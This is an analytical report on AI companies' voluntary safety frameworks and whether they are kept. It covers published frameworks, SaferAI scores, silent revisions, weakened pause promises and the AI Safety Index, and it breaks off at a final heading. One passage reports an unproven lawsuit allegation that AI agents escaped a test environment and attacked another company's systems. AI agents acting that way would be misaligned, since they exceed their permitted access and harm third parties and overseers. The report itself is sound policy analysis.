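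The biggest advantage of peer pressure among AI companies is that customers can switch to a rival, investors can sell their shares and researchers can leave, all within weeks. By contrast, few voters had heard of the European guidelines. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China decided how fully to comply with the standards based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected customers to impose.

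These groups do not always want more caution, though. Most customers care more about whether a model is useful and reliable than whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Investors may punish a delay faster than a broken safety promise. Staff are probably the most useful audience. Some of them know about a skipped test long before outsiders do, and a company that depends on scarce researchers cannot easily replace those who resign over it.

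## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept the promises?

At the last full count, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. Most frameworks contain few promises that an outsider could check, especially where keeping them would require a large sacrifice. Nobody outside the companies can say how often they follow their own rules, but critics have found several cases where companies apparently broke them.

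### Who has published a framework

The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of what they have published. An earlier report by METR, from August 2024, noted which companies already had a policy before Seoul. Together they give this count:

| What the company has published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A framework, before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
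| A framework, since the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 9 |
| Some other document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 6 |

The commitments can account for at most nine of the frameworks, since three companies already had one. That is still a fair result for promises without penalties. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, much as some European governments repackaged old measures in their national programmes. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

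Some companies that did publish did so late or incompletely. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released the final version that August. About a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met the pledge.

The six companies without a framework have been slow to respond to criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) listed the same six in a version revised in or after February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only two of them, Mistral and Z.ai. Neither had published a framework by then, 16 months after the deadline.

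The six include all three Chinese signatories. The organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but only Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined at first. Alibaba and DeepSeek have never signed. Experts who reviewed the evidence for the Future of Life Institute thought that Z.ai mostly deferred to Chinese regulation, which requires companies to report unlawful content but is not aimed at catastrophic risks.

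Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Mistral may therefore have written a framework that the public cannot see. That could satisfy a regulator, but the Seoul commitments included publishing it.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the 12 published frameworks promise. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, and scored every framework on each one from 0% to 100%. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 75% on one it covered in substantial detail. Firm promises, such as "we will", scored higher than loose ones, such as "we may consider". The criteria had different weights but fell into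 four groups that counted equally.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best-scoring company on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
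| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for instance with safeguards and security | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance, such as oversight and audits | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledged. The criteria draw on practices that nuclear operators and airlines took decades to develop. The gap between the median and the ceiling is more worrying, because it compares AI companies only with each other.

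Early researchers hoped the open method would help European officials learn from their peers, and such learning ought to be easier for AI companies. Their frameworks are public, and Stelling and colleagues put the documentation they reviewed at just over 100 pages, which one person could read in a few days. Yet good ideas often did not spread from one company to another. Anthropic had an executive responsible for overseeing its framework, while eight companies scored zero on that criterion. OpenAI scored 90% for having a standing committee to review test results and advise its leaders, and the next-best companies scored 25%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of its compliance, but most companies promised nothing as specific.

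Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, audits and board committees, and an AI company could copy these practices without any scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggested that weak governance might be a problem of adoption. Weak risk analysis may be more a problem of innovation, because nobody has yet worked out how to analyse frontier AI risks well.

METR's comparisons show that most of the later frameworks follow the outline of the first three, so companies have learned something from one another. But they mainly adopted the outline, without many of the features that would let someone inside or outside the company challenge a decision.

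The 54% figure probably overstates what a leading developer could easily promise. It takes the best of 12 scores on every criterion, so it includes any scoring errors in the companies' favour. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues noted that such companies may publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. One of these companies, G42, came third overall and had help from SaferAI in writing its framework. Still, these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points on governance.

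The frameworks were vaguest about the most important decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks did not define words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in measurable terms. Most companies hedged their promise to pause, and several have since weakened it. OpenAI's leaders kept responsibility for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the framework made the final decisions.

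Several companies also measured risk against what other companies were doing. Meta's critical threshold, for example, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. Under this kind of rule, one company's dangerous release makes the next company's release easier to justify. The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead. That disadvantage is real, but a promise that lapses when competitors misbehave offers little protection against a race between them.

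Promises about computer security were more definite. The peer ceiling was 74% for measures that protect a model from theft, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse of a deployed model. Security teams could borrow established standards, so companies seem able to write precise commitments when they know what good practice looks like.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

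Stelling and colleagues took the frameworks as written. Testing whether companies keep their promises is harder, and the most systematic attempt covers the earlier commitments to the White House. Seven companies made these in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights, reporting publicly on each model's capabilities and limits, and sharing information about risks.

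*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave one point for each question on which they found enough. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, although Apple had only about five months to show results.

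At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments. Companies scored particularly poorly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of these companies hardly develop their own models, so the commitment did not suit them well. Others may protect their weights without disclosing it, since details of their defences could help a thief.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. This looks better than the record of Responsible Care's members, but King and Lenox could measure emissions, while the White House study measured what companies said about themselves. The forum's members were also among the largest and most closely watched AI developers, and would probably have published more than the others anyway.

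The study relied on companies' own publications, so a company could score low because it was secretive or high because it publicized itself well. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence. Some questions were also easy to pass. A company got a point for advancing AI safety research, but several signatories had been doing that for years, and continuing to do so would be shallow compliance at best in the European studies' terms.

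The study also could not show whether the commitments changed anything, because it did not compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. The researchers recommended that companies making such promises publish a report after six months on what they had done to meet each one, partly so that outsiders could see what was new.

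OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written before the Paris summit, is one such report. It describes relevant work, including tests by outside groups and by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, but it also mentions a clean-energy hackathon and a telephone number for ChatGPT. It does not identify any commitment that OpenAI had failed to meet. A reader would learn a good deal about OpenAI's activities but could not easily match them to its promises.

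### Promises that companies appear to have missed

The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (November 2025) reported that the implementation of safety frameworks "can be mixed". The clearest failures involve documents, because outsiders can see when one is missing.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. In its defence, the framework was still a draft. But the draft also set specific thresholds, and Grok 4's abilities in cyber tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final version a month later, it had removed those thresholds.

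The most detailed accusation concerns OpenAI. In May 2026, the company published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect that January and binds companies to the frameworks they write. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three.

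OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without assigning any tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. OpenAI had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control, so the assessments could not replace all four tiers. OpenAI's reply also did not explain why it had promised tiers and then left them out. The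 published reports clearly fell short of that promise, though whether this broke the law is a legal question.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" before AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems in July. These allegations are unproven. If the court upholds them, they will matter more than a missing table of risk tiers, because they concern how OpenAI handled dangerous models.

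Other promises are too open-ended to count as broken. Meta promised in its latest framework to publish a description of how it wants its most advanced models to behave. The Future of Life Institute had found no such description by June 2026, but still listed Meta's framework as "substantially implemented", a label that requires only most of the policies to be in place. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that they had done so successfully, but did not say which companies had shared what.

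A company's statements about itself are more credible when they are unflattering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Seoul commitments ask companies to share detailed information with governments only "as appropriate", which is so loose that having no such requirement does not clearly breach them.

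By the same reasoning, OpenAI deserves some credit for rating Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and means that the model could carry out advanced attacks on its own. A company that cared only about looking good on paper would have avoided that rating if it could. Several companies also deserve credit for adding extra safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. These are the best signs that frameworks affect what companies do as well as what they write, but companies with such dangerous models would have had other reasons to add safeguards, including the fear of lawsuits.

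### What can be said for the companies

Frameworks are new, and most companies have had one for less than two years. When European governments wrote their employment plans, they already had labour ministries, statistics and decades of experience with unemployment policy. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to write rules for abilities that their models don't yet have.

Some vagueness can be prudent, because a company that commits to one particular test may find a year later that the test measures the wrong thing. It might then have to pause a harmless model or, worse, might release a dangerous one that had passed. Stelling and colleagues distinguished between two uses of a safety framework. It can help a company develop its own risk management, in which case loose wording and frequent changes may be appropriate. It can also let regulators and the public hold the company to account, which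 requires promises they can verify. The researchers judged that the current frameworks were better suited to the first use.

This defence works better for some omissions than for others. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a highly capable model was only 6%, but nobody knows how to guarantee that such a model stays under human control, so it would be unreasonable to demand a finished solution. Despite this scientific uncertainty, a company can still name who can stop a release, appoint an auditor or publish test results on the day a model comes out.

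The frameworks have also helped critics. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's reports with the company's own framework and published its accusation within days of Astra's release. Like the Austrian campaigners who quoted their government's childcare targets, it succeeded largely because it had specific commitments to check, in this case four risks and three tiers. If OpenAI had promised only to take "appropriate" steps, the Midas Project would have had little to check the reports against.

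Specific promises are therefore risky for companies. Stelling and colleagues accepted that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but argued that this was part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. A company's lawyers may see it differently, since OpenAI faces a possible fine over tiers it chose to include, while Mistral has no published framework that it could be accused of breaking. Unless customers, investors or governments penalise vagueness too, companies have a reason to make their next frameworks less specific.

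## What happens to safety commitments when companies revise them?

When companies have changed existing commitments in their own safety frameworks, they have usually weakened them, and they left out or obscured almost two thirds of the changes they made when describing their revisions. Since April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have each loosened their rules for when they would hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic gave up the most explicit promise, but did so openly and for serious reasons. Even so, outsiders can hardly rely on a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

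The EU kept its 70% employment target until 2010, so anyone could see that the EU had missed it. An AI company that is about to miss a target can change the target first. The Seoul commitments allow this if the company explains its changes publicly.

### How many changes companies leave out

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared what companies changed in their frameworks with what they told readers about the changes. Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material only if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company promised, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

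Zhu then read each company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted the material changes into three groups. Zhu counted a change as announced if someone reading only the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the account did not identify it.

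The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. There are two versions:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In February 2026 Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic had announced 28, partly announced 31 and not mentioned 27. Counting partly announced changes as unannounced gives a strict rate of 67% (58/86), and counting only the unmentioned ones gives a lenient rate of 31% (27/86). One unmentioned change dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, but it mostly explained why the policy had changed and did not list the changes.

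| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
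| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes in these eight revisions, 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so they have no rate of silent changes.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's, and one by xAI with only four such changes. Companies also added 173 commitments, so new and strengthened commitments together (about 250) slightly outnumber those weakened, removed or moved. But counting gives every commitment equal weight, and a new reporting duty may not make up for a lost promise to stop.

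Companies were also less clear about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of a changed commitment about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the change clear when it was a weakening. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

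These figures are less precise than they look. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran all the reliability checks. Their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore steadier, but it also depends on how finely the text is divided, and was 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment. Eight revisions are also too few to show reliably what kind of account works best.

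Companies could easily show more clearly what they changed. Anthropic has published redlines, copies with every edit marked, for five smaller revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 might have been unreadable, but readers could have followed a list of changed commitments.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. The policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

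Version 2.0, from October 2024, was looser. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for instance with simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, where the company said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The policy still required Anthropic to pause training in some circumstances.

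Anthropic also widened the exception for competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without sufficient safeguards.

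Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

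- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

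Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless, but now promises weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

OpenAI introduced its own exception in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI disclosed this change in its changelog, but not that it had replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on outside testing.

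Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its framework. When deciding whether to deploy a model, the company may now consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The new version also made the threshold for models that speed up AI research less precise. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it had sped up progress substantially from the 2020 to 2024 rate, or could do so, for example by doubling it. Now the model must already "have been used" to speed up progress, and the comparison is with unspecified "historical rates". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

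Under Meta's first framework, the rule for models that reached the high-risk threshold was "Do not release". In April 2026 Meta replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations" and recorded the change in its changelog. The practical difference may be smaller than these headings suggest, because the old rule already included an instruction to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Meta had made a less visible change in March 2025, when it replaced the version 1.1 file without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

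According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts". Anthropic now appears to promise less than it did in Seoul, because the promise to stop that companies made there has no exception for careless competitors.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others handled them. In the earlier model of a company's incentives, a company that acts alone loses money, but on Anthropic's argument it could also make everyone else less safe.

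Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubted the argument that a pause would alarm governments and lead them to act. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He described a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused on such evidence would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

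The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. If staff concluded a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop work for years. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. This is a strong argument, because a promise to pause is of little use if it discourages the company from finding out when it should pause.

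Some required safeguards were also unachievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect them from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing or something close to it. The earlier goal of making it hard to trick Claude into helping with biological weapons had been ambitious but achievable. Teams with different priorities worked together on it, and Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy.

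Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which Anthropic grades itself, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare these documents across companies and that companies will compete to produce better ones. This is close to the open method of coordination. Karnofsky accepts that such policies work mainly where people inside the organisation already take them seriously, a limit that researchers also found in Europe.

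Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or admitted that it was unlikely to pause and offered more transparency instead. They preferred the last option.

### What the critics reply

Few critics think Anthropic should have stopped work just to honour its old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called that policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that the company had benefited from a promise it did not keep. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

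Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision, but one of the company's researchers had earlier promoted such policies in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*, and another post by an employee dismissed a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were. He called this poor judgement and accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

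Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that loosening a commitment is wrong. Mowshowitz objected that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the promise. If critics excuse every well-argued revision, a company loses nothing by promising too much and revising later. Karnofsky replied that revision was far from easy and that he had worked on this one for about a year. That shows the revision was difficult within the company, but outsiders had no say in the outcome.

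Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed its most capable models. Neither would have given rivals the lead. The argument about careless rivals is therefore a good reason not to promise to pause alone for long, but it does not explain why Anthropic promised so little in place of a pause.

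### Honest adaptation or a promise for show?

Companies may have revised their commitments in good faith, having made promises about a technology they did not yet understand and corrected them as they learned more. Another possible explanation is what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a formal structure for show while acting independently of it.

The simplest form of decoupling does not fit the largest changes. A company that cared only about appearances would have kept an impressive promise to pause and ignored it when a pause was due. Anthropic instead dropped its promise before having to act on it, and accepted the criticism. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed, including the hope that its thresholds would create agreement about the risks. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their main changes too.

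The smaller changes fit decoupling better. Zhu argued that if companies were careless, their accounts would be incomplete, but no more so for weakened commitments than for other changes. An organisation concerned with appearances would describe what it had added and say less about what it had loosened. Zhu did not infer that anyone meant to mislead, since the people who write a changelog may be proudest of the new parts. The evidence is also indirect, because Zhu compared documents with each other and did not measure whether companies did what they had written.

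Timing is harder to interpret. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the biological threat came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, which insider theft would hardly affect. That is plausible, but Karnofsky later wrote that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Companies often discover that a safeguard is too difficult just when they need it, so a revision made at that point could reflect either learning or convenience.

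Anthropic's actions since February 2026 are better evidence. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so this shows only that the Roadmap has not been purely cosmetic.

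Anthropic gave up more with the delay it announced on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), so investors do not always punish caution.

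This counts against the view that Anthropic's commitment to safety is only for show. It does not refute the argument about careless rivals, because six weeks may be too short for a rival to overtake Anthropic. It also does not replace the old promise, because Anthropic chose when to stop and will decide when to resume. If it had kept training in November, critics would have struggled to name a commitment it had broken.

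## Do public scorecards and shared indicators improve AI safety practice?

Public scorecards have persuaded some AI companies to disclose more, but nobody has shown that they make companies more careful. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. It has graded companies four times since November 2024. The leading companies' grades rose at first and have hardly moved since December 2025, while xAI's has dropped to a fail. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss an indicator of their own, based on how well a model predicts text. This indicator is more precise than a panel's grades, but it measures how capable a model is, which doesn't show whether the model is safe.

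### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers how companies prepare for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Some indicators concern conduct, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release, and others concern documents, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy.

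Staff at the institute collect public evidence on each company and send each one a 35-question survey. They then pass the evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. Each expert grades the domains that match their expertise, from A+ to F, against a fixed standard. Unlike a ranking, a fixed standard lowers every company's grade for a failing they all share. For example, none of the nine had run a trial with human volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause serious harm.

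The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. If the experts weighted the indicators evenly, whistleblowing would account for an eighth of a company's overall grade, because it takes up three of the four governance indicators. The company's record on the Seoul commitments would account for a sixtieth, because it is one of ten indicators under information sharing.

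Two other indicators under information sharing are hard to defend as measures of safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey. They also get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute promoted, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is controllable. A careful company could have good reasons not to sign that statement.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it could not verify what companies told it and had to assume their official reports were truthful. It also left out some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. A low grade may therefore partly reflect secrecy, as in the study of the White House commitments.

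### What happened to the grades

| Company | November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.65) |
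| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The scores in the last column use the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute appears to round down. OpenAI gets a C for 2.28 because a C+ starts at 2.3, although one passage of the report gives it a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

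All three leading companies improved between the first two editions, but the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, which may explain some of the improvement. Since December 2025 their scores have fallen slightly: Anthropic's from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01. Changes this small mean very little, because if one of four experts grading a domain lowers a company from a B to a C, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. The panel also gained a member in 2026. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

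xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss in this way. Reviewers found gaps in its testing and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But the 2026 edition also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and xAI failed the domain that contains them, where reviewers criticised reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, which left the experts with less evidence in its favour. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a change in what the institute measured or in what xAI disclosed.

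### Did the grades change anything?

More companies now answer the survey than at first. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five took part in the December 2025 edition, and called this a win for transparency. The number was still five in 2026, although the institute graded one more company. Meta answered that year, but for the first time xAI did not.

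Whistleblowing policies offer a more specific example. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy, and the institute urged the others to do the same. Anthropic had done so by June 2026. The request was clear and easy to meet, much like the guideline that Irish officials used to win support for their scheme for young jobseekers. However, whistleblower campaigners were asking for the same thing, and no other company in the index has followed. Publishing a policy also doesn't guarantee that a company will treat whistleblowers well. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

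Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, helped by a more detailed safety framework and by rewards for people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The improvement looks real, but in the same framework Meta loosened its rule on when to hold back a dangerous model. Reviewers also criticized the framework for narrowing the range of risks it covers and giving the board no power over deployment.

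Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute itself noted that they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company legally required to publish a framework would probably have written a better one even without grades. Z.ai, by contrast, has been in all four editions without publishing a framework.

The retreat from promises to pause is stronger evidence against the index. All four of the highest-ranked companies weakened those promises, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept first place, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Any penalty had little effect on the overall score because the retreat mainly concerned one of the six domains, and the experts could offset it with credit for other things. A company that cared only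 about its grade could drop its most demanding promise and recover the lost points with better documents.

The reviewers also warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their models as safer than others when the differences are marginal. The leading company in the index could do this truthfully, because its C+ is the best grade. Nobody has shown that customers or investors pay attention to the index, so it may lack the audience that made governments care about their Doing Business rank.

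### What a causal test would need

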